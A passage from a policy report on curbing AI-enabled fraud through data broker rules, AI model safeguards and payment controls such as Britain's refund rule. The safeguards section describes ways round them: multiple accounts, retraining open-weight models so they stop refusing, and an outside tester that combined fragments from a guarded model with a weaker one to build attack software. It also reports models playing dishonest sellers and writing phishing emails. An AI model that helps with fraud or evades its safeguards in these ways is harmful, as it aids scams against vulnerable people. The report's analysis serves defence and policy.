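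The closest thing to a national check on data buyers was a rule proposed by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending. It would have put more brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows companies to supply consumer reports only for approved purposes, such as a decision on a loan or a job. According to the Joint Economic Committee Minority, the rule would have limited brokers' ability to sell sensitive information. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect. A fraudster could have lied about the purpose, but a broker that sold lists of elderly sweepstakes players to anyone with a credit card would have had trouble naming an approved purpose for those sales.

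Companies pay when they fail to protect data, but probably too little to change their behavior. After hackers used a software flaw that Equifax already knew about, the company agreed to pay up to $425 million to the people affected, or less than $3 each. After the 2023 breach at National Public Data, plaintiffs in a class action alleged that the broker had not used multi-factor authentication or encryption. Both are ordinary precautions, so a rule requiring them would cost a broker little.

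### Other states, Congress and Europe

Other states have restricted sales more than California has, and New Jersey went furthest with a law signed on 30 June 2026. It bans almost everybody from selling sensitive data about residents, even with their consent (ZwillGen, 2026). According to Ogletree, a law firm, the penalty is $50,000 for each record sold or offered for sale, with exceptions for healthcare organisations and financial institutions that federal privacy laws already cover. The fine for one record is larger than SalesIntel's whole penalty, and the fine for a list of 5,000 people could in theory reach $250 million.

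The New Jersey law could stop much of the trade that the mail-fraud cases exposed. Greenwood (2026), in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'*, describes the law as covering age, ethnicity, race and religion. If it does cover age, a list of elderly residents would be illegal whatever else it contained. The law also makes companies register if they sell information about their own customers to brokers. California's definition of a broker leaves these companies out. Epsilon built its database from customer records of this kind.

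New Jersey's regulators have postponed data broker registration until spring 2027 and said they would consider complaints about the law's lack of clarity when enforcing the ban, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

| State | Main restriction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Registration and deletion through one website | Brokers must process requests since August 2026 |
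| New Jersey | Near-total ban on selling sensitive data | Ban in force since June 2026, registration from spring 2027 |
| Maryland | Ban on selling sensitive data | Passed in 2024 |
| Connecticut | Registration, a deletion website and a ban on selling precise location data | Registration from January 2027, website by July 2028 |
| Delaware | Ban on selling sensitive data unless strictly necessary for something the person requested | Signed in September 2026 |

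The Maryland entry comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Brokers & Beyond*, which adds that Oregon and Virginia have banned sales of particular kinds of sensitive data. The Delaware entry comes from MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). Connecticut will also let people get a list of the third parties that bought their data, according to PYMNTS's *Connecticut vs. California's Data Broker Laws* (2026). That could help investigators and fraud victims trace the source of a scammer's information, which can't be identified from the official complaint figures.

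House Republicans' SECURE Data Act could undo some of this by replacing 22 state privacy laws with one national standard. At a hearing in June 2026, supporters argued that a single rule would help small businesses, while critics said it would weaken stronger state laws such as California's, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Later that month, House members announced a deal on a children's online safety bill that included provisions on data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

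In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, not just data brokers. It requires a legal ground for handling the data, such as the person's consent, and sets stricter conditions for health data. Some legal scholars think the brokers' business model can't comply with it at all. But Gueorguieva and colleagues report that regulators mostly investigate one company at a time, without systematic oversight, and struggle to find out what brokers do. Although Europe's rules are stronger on paper, some academics have suggested that it copy California's registry, which gives the state a better idea of whom to regulate.

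Losses to impersonation fraud have recently fallen in Britain, whose data protection law is based on the GDPR. This is only weak evidence that such laws reduce fraud, because payment checks and warnings may explain the fall.

### Do brokers delete what people ask them to?

CalPrivacy tells residents that DROP can reduce scams and the risk of targeted fraud, but its page gives no measurements. The best evidence so far is about whether opting out works at all, and most of it comes from before DROP opened.

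Gueorguieva and colleagues checked the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in California in 2025. Only 9% published every figure the law requires on the requests they had received, and 45% published none. We can infer little about fraud from this, because a broker can delete records properly and still forget to publish its statistics. Brokers also face no fine for failing to publish them.

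In a second, more important test, the researchers tried to find out how a consumer would submit requests to 250 of the brokers, and weighted the results to represent all 522. About 43% didn't let people exercise all six of their legal rights, and about 12% had no working way to request deletion, the right that would protect people most. Many others made requests tedious. About 37% demanded proof of identity for requests that legally don't need it, 20% asked for hard-to-find or sensitive details such as a device identifier or Social Security number, and one made the researchers solve eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

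Brokers that published their figures said they had fulfilled more than 80% of deletion requests. These figures are hard to trust, because an audit found that only 27 of 457 exactly matched what the same brokers had told the state. The audit also didn't test whether brokers really deleted the records, and it covered only registered brokers. Unregistered brokers are presumably no better.

*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* tested the commercial alternative to restricting brokers. These services charge a subscription, usually between $20 and $300 a year, to find a customer's records at many brokers and request their removal. The researchers gave 71 people in the United States subscriptions to one of four services and collected the results after 30 days. On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they found for each person, but only 41.1% of the records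 found were about the right person. If the services removed correct and incorrect matches at the same rate, about a fifth of the records they found were both the customer's own and removed.

The 30 days may have been too short for some brokers, which would make the services look worse than they are. Most participants were students, who probably have fewer records with brokers than a retired homeowner does. Coverage is a more lasting problem. Only ten brokers appeared on the lists of all ten services, and about 72% of the brokers they covered had not registered with any of the four states that kept registers. DROP is free and legally binding, but it can't reach those unregistered companies, some of which may not meet the legal definition of a broker.

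Opt-out pages can also be hard to find. In August 2025, WIRED reported that brokers had added code to these pages that keeps them out of search results. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to five of the companies. Four removed the code or had already done so by the time they replied. The fifth, Findem, didn't reply and kept the code.

The companies gave different explanations for the code. Comscore traced its code to a page from 2003 and couldn't say why anyone had added it. Telesign blamed a default setting in a search tool, and 6sense said the code was meant to limit spam. Even without the code, some of Telesign's opt-out links would have been hard to find because they were in privacy notices of more than 9,000 words. Only 6sense said it paid outside auditors to check how visible its opt-out options were and how often requests succeeded.

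A few letters from a senator led the companies to restore most of these opt-out pages to search results, so hiding the pages evidently wasn't very valuable to them. The inquiry didn't measure how many more people opted out afterwards. The companies mostly sell business contacts, advertising measurement or identity checks, so they aren't an obvious source of data for future sweepstakes fraud.

CalPrivacy could use DROP to find out whether deletion reduces fraud. Brokers began processing requests in August 2026, so researchers could ask people who signed up early how many scam calls and messages they received before and after that month. They could then compare the change with that of people who signed up later, whose data was still on sale in the autumn. Comparing people who signed up with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who sign up are probably more careful.

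### What restrictions can't reach

Leaked data can't be taken back, and Social Security numbers and dates of birth almost never change, so deleting brokers' records does little for someone whose number has already leaked from Equifax or National Public Data. But people move and change phone numbers, so stolen copies of those details go out of date while brokers keep updating their own files. Deletion also leaves less data to steal in future breaches. Existing leaks are therefore a strong objection to restricting brokers as a way to reduce identity theft, but a weaker one for scams that need a current phone number.

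Agents can rebuild some of a broker's file from public pages, but some of those pages belong to people-search sites, so agents lose access to records removed from those sites. Agents also mostly can't find traits that nobody publishes. This suggests restricting people-search pages and lists of sensitive traits first, and treating names and work email addresses as a lower priority.

Opt-out rights may also fail to reach the people most at risk. Somebody who has paid a fake psychic 20 times doesn't think of the payments as fraud, and most of the cryptocurrency victims whom the FBI contacted hadn't realised they were being defrauded. Letting relatives file a request helps a little, but it is better to change the default so that people don't have to ask. Gueorguieva and colleagues give the example of Apple, which at first hid the iPhone's setting for limiting tracking deep in the menus. Few people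 used it until Apple started showing the choice when an app opened, and then use soared. Bans on selling sensitive data go further, because they protect even people who never hear about the law.

Foreign sellers are harder to control. CalPrivacy has acted against WINR Data Pty Ltd, whose name suggests an Australian or South African company, so regulators can sometimes reach sellers abroad. But that company was willing to settle, and a criminal reseller abroad would ignore the order. The reseller has to buy the data from someone first, though, and many of those suppliers are American companies that a ban or a buyer check would cover. None of these measures would remove the copies that foreign buyers already hold.

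A broad ban on brokers' data sales could also make some frauds easier, because lenders and insurers buy that data to check identities and detect fraud. New Jersey's exception for financial institutions partly addresses this problem, but it also keeps detailed files in circulation. Services that only confirm whether details match are safer, because they help banks a great deal but are much less useful to a fraudster who needs the missing details.

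Political campaigns have complained about the cost of restrictions. New Jersey will charge brokers between $5,000 and $1.5 million a year to register, and a Republican voter-data company told Greenwood it might have to drop the state from its files. Spread over New Jersey's 6.7 million registered voters, the top fee is about 22 cents per voter. Since brokers sell the same record many times, fraudsters would pay only a small part of that. High fees therefore seem a poor way to fight fraud, especially since honest buyers pay them too.

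American free speech law may limit the bans. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for use in drug marketing, because it burdened speech based on its content and who was speaking. Brokers could make the same argument about lists of patients or voters, and ZwillGen has raised the possibility of a legal challenge to New Jersey's law. A broad ban may be easier to defend than a narrow one, because the Court suggested that Vermont could have protected privacy better by allowing sales only in a few well-justified cases. Requiring brokers to delete data on request seems safer still, since the person described makes the choice. A duty to check buyers may also be easier to defend than a ban, because brokers could still sell the same information to anyone who passes the check.

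## Would safeguards on AI models reduce fraud?

An AI company is more likely than a data broker to notice fraud, because the broker sees an order for 5,000 names, while the AI company handles the messages its customers write to those people. Safeguards at AI companies probably prevent some fraud, mostly by making it harder to run a long operation on a commercial model. They do little against a fraudster who needs only a few thousand short emails, since he can already produce those profitably with a small model on one rented processor.

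### What each safeguard relies on

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it trains its recent models to refuse harmful requests, screens for misuse with separate software, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. AI companies can also check who their customers are, or limit tools such as bulk email and voice cloning.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Main gap for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The request and the conversation so far | The request looks like honest work |
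| Screening requests and outputs | Resemblance to known scams | Honest appeals for money can look similar |
| Watching accounts | Repetition over days and many conversations | Fraudsters can spread work over several accounts or companies |
| Checking customers | Identity documents, payment details, company records | Stolen identities and front companies |
| Limits on tools | The number of emails or calls, or a speaker's consent to voice cloning | Fraudsters can use another company's tool |

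Limits on tools don't require anyone to judge the customer's intentions. A cap on emails to strangers applies equally to a charity and a fraudster, and a voice-cloning service can ask the speaker to record their consent regardless of how the cloned voice will be used. But an AI company controls only its own tools, and anyone can send a model's text from an ordinary mail program.

### Judging a single request

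Academics routinely write invitations like those in the German university experiment. The deception lay in the sender's identity and the link's destination, and a user can have a model write the invitation without revealing either. Searching for facts about a named person is just as ambiguous, since recruiters, journalists and prospective tenants checking a landlord all do it. A model that refused all such requests would mostly turn away honest people.

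An AI model can ask what a request is for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation than previous models. Such questions may deter a careless fraudster, but an experienced one will have an answer ready.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, shows how hard safeguards are to get right. Reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended. It also accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't check somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. It did worse than its predecessor in long test conversations about tracking and surveillance, probably the closest category to looking up a named person.

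Screening software can examine the finished email instead. Heiding and colleagues gave 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written their own phishing emails. They report that it flagged 97% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. It did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what the email was for.

Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, and the true rate could be as high as about 15%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem if phishing is rare. If customers write a million emails a day with a company's model and one in a thousand is phishing, the screen would catch about 970 phishing emails and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 legitimate ones, so about nine in ten flagged emails would be legitimate.

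The same flags are much more useful when the company counts them by account. A fraudster who writes 1,000 emails would get about 970 flags, while an honest business that writes 1,000 would get about ten. The count is less reliable for a charity that sends the same emotional appeal to every donor, because a screen that flags one copy will probably flag them all.

### How often models refuse

The commercial models that Heiding and colleagues used in 2024 did not reliably refuse to help. Newer models do much better on the tests that AI companies publish. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without any instructions from Anthropic, as a software developer might use it, the model gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time, so about one harmful request in 19 succeeded. In the consumer app, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, the rate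 of harmless responses was 99.5%, so about one in 210 succeeded.

Those rates probably understate how well the released model is protected, because Anthropic graded the answers strictly and left out the extra monitoring it runs on that model. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, so it is not evidence of a difference on fraud.

OpenAI publishes a score for "nonviolent illicit behavior", its closest category to fraud. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely in 99.7% of difficult cases, up from 93.4% for the earlier GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when a user asks it to carry out a harmful task with tools, including committing fraud.

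Company tests make refusal more likely because they use requests already classed as harmful. Independent tests on fraud itself are less reassuring. In Squire's garden furniture experiment, eight of ten current models nearly always played the dishonest seller. A model may be more likely to comply in a simulation than with a real victim, but it often cannot distinguish the two. In 2025, Reuters journalists got several dozen usable phishing emails from five chatbots.

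Some newer tests come closer to real fraud by spreading a harmful purpose over a conversation. Anthropic's policy experts tried a romance scam in which the requests became more harmful over time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 could generally tell when a conversation was heading towards harm, even if each request looked reasonable. OpenAI ran similar tests on self-harm and violence, and also tried giving the model safety signals from the user's earlier conversations. Those signals should be useful against fraud, because a scammer with 30 victims has 30 conversations that look much more suspicious together than apart.

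### What a company can see across many requests

The best argument for safeguards is that large frauds are repetitive. A worker in a scam compound may send 1,200 messages a day, in several languages, and tell every recipient roughly the same story, a pattern that no honest customer quite matches. The AI company also sees when the account is active, what software the customer asks for and which names recur.

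An AI company's customers sometimes reveal their whole operation through their requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts behind a political influence campaign that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage replies on several social networks. The accounts also had it extract usernames, format spreadsheets and polish their work reports. Although none of this is fraud, a scam business needs much of the same office work.

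OpenAI has banned accounts used for fraud. Its *Scam operations* (2025) reports action within three months against networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They had used ChatGPT for scripts, translation, impersonation and replies to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency to young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some requests by hand and also ran an automated chatbot, so AI already handled part of the conversation. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that other accounts OpenAI banned had posed as law firms and U.S. officials.

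A company that finds a scam can also warn others. OpenAI shares what it learns with partners "where appropriate", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Warnings matter because a single AI company rarely sees the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious operations seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models for different steps.

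Lists of bans can't show how much fraud the bans prevented, because they count only the accounts that a company caught. Insiders at scam compounds interviewed from late 2024 onwards still described daily use of ChatGPT, so bans were not keeping the compounds out then. Operators also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a Russian influence operation that returned after earlier action against it.

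### How fast a ban has to come

A ban hurts a fraudster only if a new account costs something. Suppose an AI company required identity documents, and a fraudster had to buy a stolen identity for each new account at $100, the highest price that insiders gave Gressel and colleagues. At the German university's click rate and the middle conversion rate of 2.35%, an AI email earns 28 cents in profit if the address is free. The fraudster would recover the $100 after about 360 emails, or about 2,400 at the lowest conversion rate, 0.6%.

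If the company needs 1,000 emails to recognise the fraud, a ban makes the account unprofitable at the lowest conversion rate but still leaves a good profit at the middle rate. Without an identity check, a new account costs almost nothing, so a ban only briefly interrupts the fraud. Identity checks and account monitoring are therefore much more effective together than either is alone.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of borderline request from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could then ask for the same email and get different answers, which partly solves the problem of judging a request on its own. But this safeguard works only after an account has built up a suspicious history, so new accounts would still get the benefit of the doubt.

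A long romance fraud gives a company more time to act than an email campaign does. A worker who spends weeks on each victim produces thousands of messages before any large payment arrives, and a ban in the third week can waste that work. But if the fraudster kept copies of the messages, another model could continue the conversation.

### Models that nobody watches

The German university experiment provides the strongest argument against relying on safeguards. Czybik and colleagues assumed that an attacker would avoid commercial services to stay hidden, and they used only open-weight models on their own computers. No AI company could have screened the requests or banned the account. Developers train many open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but whoever runs the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

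Fraudsters who switch to such models give up some clicks. The small models got clicks from 10% of recipients, while the researcher who wrote by hand got 24%. If the best commercial models write as well as that researcher did, the $136 payout and middle conversion rate used earlier give the profit at each click rate.

| Profit per email | Small local model (10% click) | Model as good as the researcher (24% click) |
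|---|---|---|
| Free address | $0.28 | $0.73 |
| Name bought for 4 cents | $0.24 | $0.69 |
| Name bought for 20 cents | $0.08 | $0.53 |

On these assumptions, perfect safeguards on commercial models would cut the profit on a free address by about 60% and on a 20-cent name by about 85%, but both campaigns would still make money. The effect on bought names is larger because the broker charges the same whichever model writes the email. Model safeguards and more expensive data therefore reinforce each other. With the stronger model, a fraudster can pay up to 73 cents for a name before losing money, compared with 28 cents with the weaker one.

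The gap is probably smaller by now. Czybik and colleagues did little to tune their small models, and companies such as DeepSeek and Meta have published far larger ones, which need more expensive computers but should write better. The 60% is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate, unless the best commercial models now write much better than the researcher did in seven minutes. Nobody has compared current open-weight and commercial models on the same recipients.

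Holding a conversation takes a more capable model than writing a short email. But the agent that kept up a false identity for a week ran on models available by early 2025. An open-weight model less than about 20 months behind the commercial leaders would now match the models that agent used. The ability this fraud requires stays roughly the same each year while models improve, so keeping scammers off the newest models does little more than delay the fraud.

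Trajectory Labs, an outside tester for Anthropic, found that a weaker model can supply what a model with safeguards refuses to. It spent about 74 hours trying to get attack software out of Claude Fable 5.1 and never got a working attack from that model alone. In four sessions it succeeded by combining harmless-looking pieces from Fable with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own. A fraudster would need the second model even less, because the dishonest part of an email may be only a false name and a link, which can be added by hand.

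Commercial safeguards still have some use. The compounds used ChatGPT because it was convenient, and running a model locally takes equipment and some skill, which a lone fraudster may not have. Fraud that uses a local model still depends on other companies. The company running the search service that Czybik and colleagues used could see thousands of look-ups, mostly for staff of a single university, though a recruitment agency's searches might look much the same.

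### The cost to honest users

AI companies have learned from biology and cybersecurity that strict screening annoys customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some requests on those subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they were triggered in under 5% of sessions overall. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found that about 8% of its tasks went to the weaker model, mostly science questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, another testing firm, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

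Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August Anthropic had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking riskier work such as virology. Fraud has no similar core of specialised knowledge to block. A fraud filter with the same error rate would block sales staff, recruiters, fundraisers, debt advisers and people who run phishing training, including those at the German university.

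Checking credentials can restore access for specialists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes that give vetted organisations fewer restrictions in cybersecurity and biomedical research. But nearly every business writes persuasive emails, so an AI company that vetted people for this purpose would have to vet most of its customers, and people who can't or don't want to show an identity document would lose access.

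Refusal training seems to inconvenience honest users much less than filters do. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless but sensitive test requests through the developer service, and 0.34% of them in the consumer app. These tests don't include the separate filters, and a model that lets ambiguous emails through will refuse few honest ones.

A fraud filter that looks only at wording would also block people who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, with millions of such checks a month, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That ratio doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables, because a check protects one person from one message, while a fraudster can send one script to thousands of people.

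### Rules on AI and fraud

The main new laws on advanced AI deal mostly with disasters much larger than ordinary fraud. Anthropic lists two that shape its safety work, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those risks can include theft by deception that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Ordinary scams fall far below that threshold, since the FBI's total for all AI-related complaints in 2025 was less than $1 billion.

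The EU's code comes closer to addressing fraud because it asks developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic measured the risk of manipulation with simulated influence campaigns, and a version of its model without safeguards scored within the range the company associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Such tests can't yet show how many real people would send money to a fraudster.

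The EU's AI Act requires developers to build chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and it bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to cause significant harm. Fraudsters already break older laws and will ignore both rules. The rules could still matter for commercial products, because a scammer would have a harder time posing as a girlfriend or a bank clerk with a service that always identifies itself as AI.

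American federal rules mostly cover what the fraudster does. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, ruled that the legal limits on robocalls with artificial voices also apply to AI-generated voices. An FTC rule that took effect the same year bans posing as a business or government body. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2025, would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. Higher penalties are unlikely to deter the bosses of scam compounds in Myanmar, because American police can seldom reach them.

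The proposal that would affect AI companies most is the FTC's from February 2024. It would extend the agency's rule to the impersonation of individuals, and hold a company responsible if it supplies a product that it knows, or has reason to know, is being used for such fraud. That is stricter than the laws used against Epsilon and KBM, but it would still put the heaviest burden on the companies that look hardest for fraud, because a provider that investigates its accounts keeps finding reasons to know about misuse, while a developer that publishes a model for download finds almost none. A duty to watch for fraud, with protection for companies that act promptly on what they find, would avoid penalising them for looking.

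## Would controls on payments, phone calls and email do more?

Controls on payments would probably do more than broker rules or model safeguards, because a fraudster has to collect the money no matter which list he bought or which model wrote the message. The evidence of an effect on losses is also strongest for payment controls. In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money, and losses to the frauds this rule covers fell by about a fifth. Some of that fraud seems to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. There is less evidence on phone and email controls.

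### Britain's refund rule

British banks already had to refund most payments that a thief made with stolen details. They had no general duty to refund customers who were tricked into making a payment themselves, known as authorised push payment fraud. Many large banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of customers' losses to this fraud, while firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own guarantee.

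Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund fraud victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks can hold back up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

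A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, which gives them a reason to stop the payment, though it takes nothing from the fraudster. The receiving bank's half of the loss matters most here, because that bank holds the money mule's account and, before the refund rule, generally lost nothing when a mule used it.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compares the rule's first year with 2023. Monthly losses were about 21% lower, a drop of £73 million a year. For every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, fraud fell from £181 to £116. Banks refunded 65% of all losses, including those the rule doesn't cover, up from 54%. On claims the rule covers, banks refunded 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator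 (2026).

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, which could explain some of this difference. But several firms told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had driven their spending on fraud controls. One, whose chief executive led the review, added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

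UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disputes Frontier Economics' finding that fraud fell. On UK Finance's figures, which count a fraud when the bank closes the claim, authorised payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics counts a fraud when the payment happened and includes only those that victims reported within six months. Investment frauds can take 18 months on average to come to light, so its evaluation can't show whether the rule reduced them. The two sets of figures broadly agree when both use claim dates and leave out investment fraud. The safest conclusion is that there was a fall in the types of fraud that come to light quickly.

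Stronger controls cost the banks an extra £44–56 million a year, so the rule's measured net benefit is £17–29 million. With £18 million added for frauds not yet reported, and the whole £39 million rise in fraud on payments abroad subtracted, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is larger, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but much of the economic case then depends on how much fraud would have grown, which nobody can observe.

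### Do refunds make customers careless?

Customers who know they will get their money back may check less before they pay. Banks have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, which the regulator takes as a sign that people are no less cautious. This is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm used it in more than a quarter of cases, while others never did.

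A better reason to doubt that the rule has made people careless is that most people don't know about it. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers did. The Payment Systems Regulator (2025) also found that over a third of victims said they got nothing back, and about half of those had never asked for a refund. Low awareness also makes the first year a poor guide to what will happen once most customers know about the rule. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports a finding from the regulator that refunded victims feel more vigilant afterwards, but this relies on victims' own accounts after being defrauded and doesn't cover people who have never been defrauded.

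False claims are a related worry. Banks confirmed only 0.5% of claims by value as false, although a few firms suspect more than they can prove.

### Delays and honest payers

A delay helps if the victim or the bank discovers the fraud before the money leaves. Someone who believes a grandchild is in trouble may reach the real grandchild overnight. A person who has spent two months texting an imaginary partner will probably still want to pay the next day. But UK Finance says romance scam victims can make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise, which gives the bank several chances to notice.

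Payment holds mostly inconvenience honest customers, because fraud is rare. In Britain, it accounts for £116 in every £1 million. If a bank held the riskiest 1% of that money and caught half the fraud, it would hold £10,000 to stop £58, so more than 99% of the money it delayed would be legitimate. Better detection would let the bank hold fewer payments, but most of those held would still be genuine under almost any realistic system.

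Frontier Economics found more friction since the rule, mainly for cryptocurrency, payments abroad and customers banks considered at risk, but no sign that people were using Faster Payments less. In the United States, the House Financial Services Committee advanced bills in June 2026 that would give banks more flexibility to fight payment fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026).

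Checking the payee's name is less of a burden for everyone. The customer types the name of the person or company they mean to pay, and the bank warns them if it doesn't match the account. This works against a fraudster who claims that a mule's account belongs to the victim's solicitor. It does little when the fraudster has set up a company with the same name as the fake investment, or has told the victim to expect a mismatch.

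### Where the fraud went

Losses on authorised payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The refund rule covers neither type of payment, and most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought fraudsters were adapting. The payments abroad are the stronger evidence of a shift, because cryptocurrency fraud had been growing since the spring of 2023, well before the rule, and the data behind the 21% fall already include much of it.

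Even if the rule caused the whole rise in payments abroad, that rise would offset a little over half of the £73 million. Fraudsters may also have turned to victims in countries with weaker rules, whom British figures don't cover. Agents make that shift easier because they work in many languages.

Fraud may also be shifting towards smaller sums. The number of fraudulent British payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly because of low-value purchase and advance-fee scams. Some fraudsters also seem to be splitting one large payment into several small ones. Banks have less reason to prevent small losses, because the £100 they can deduct from a refund covers many of them entirely. Firms that had followed the voluntary code applied that deduction in 53% of cases, and other firms in 93%. AI agents are most useful for frauds that bring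 in too little to pay for human labour, so this weak incentive could become more important.

### Europe and Australia

The EU's new payment rules cover fewer frauds than Britain's, but they also reach online platforms. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank, provided the customer reports it to the police. Victims of fake investments or romances would not get the same refund. Receiving banks would have to freeze suspicious payments, and platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would owe money to banks that had refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

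The Council, which represents the EU's member states, adopted the rules on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Refunds would take up to 15 business days, and banks would check the payee's name on every transfer. Banks would have 21 months to comply after the rules enter into force, and 27 months for the name checks, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). If publication follows soon after the vote, most of the rules would apply from late 2028.

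Europeans who lose money through a stolen password already have stronger protection. In October 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, heard the case of a Polish woman who entered her login on a fake bank page and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) requires the bank to refund such a payment at once and prove negligence afterwards if it wants the money back. The bank can refuse only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities.

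Australia starts with duties to prevent fraud rather than a general duty to refund victims. Under ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, banks, phone companies and digital platforms must prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, with most duties starting on 31 March 2027. ASIC, the financial regulator, will supervise the banks. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that penalties can reach A$50 million per breach and that victims will have a right to sue. Draft rules from May 2026 would also provide for refunds of verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation.

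That proposal suits the small frauds that agents make cheaper, because investigating an A$50 loss costs more than refunding it. It could also attract more false claims than Britain has confirmed, since British banks can investigate before they pay. The framework has no results yet. Sanjose (2026), in *AFCA's expanded scam powers raise new questions for insurance brokers*, puts scam losses at A$2.18 billion. Without waiting for the framework, ASIC won an A$35 million penalty from a bank over failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

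UK Finance would welcome controls that extend beyond banks. It complains that only banks refund victims, although most scams start online or by phone. The banks have a point about where frauds begin, but phone companies and platforms can't stop a transfer.

### Phone calls and logins

Caller authentication addresses one trick, making a false number appear on the victim's phone. In the system that large American phone companies have had to use since 2021, the company where a call starts adds a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller may use that number. The receiving company can then label or block calls that fail the check, which makes it harder for a fraudster to display the number of the victim's bank.

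The signature on a call verifies the number but not the caller's honesty, so a voice agent calling from a legitimately rented number passes. Calls from older networks or from abroad often arrive without a full signature. Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation nearly doubled in 2025, four years after the signature requirement began. Signatures clearly haven't stopped impersonation, but the increase doesn't show that they are useless, because many of those frauds may have used text or email. Loss figures also don't show how many calls the system blocked.

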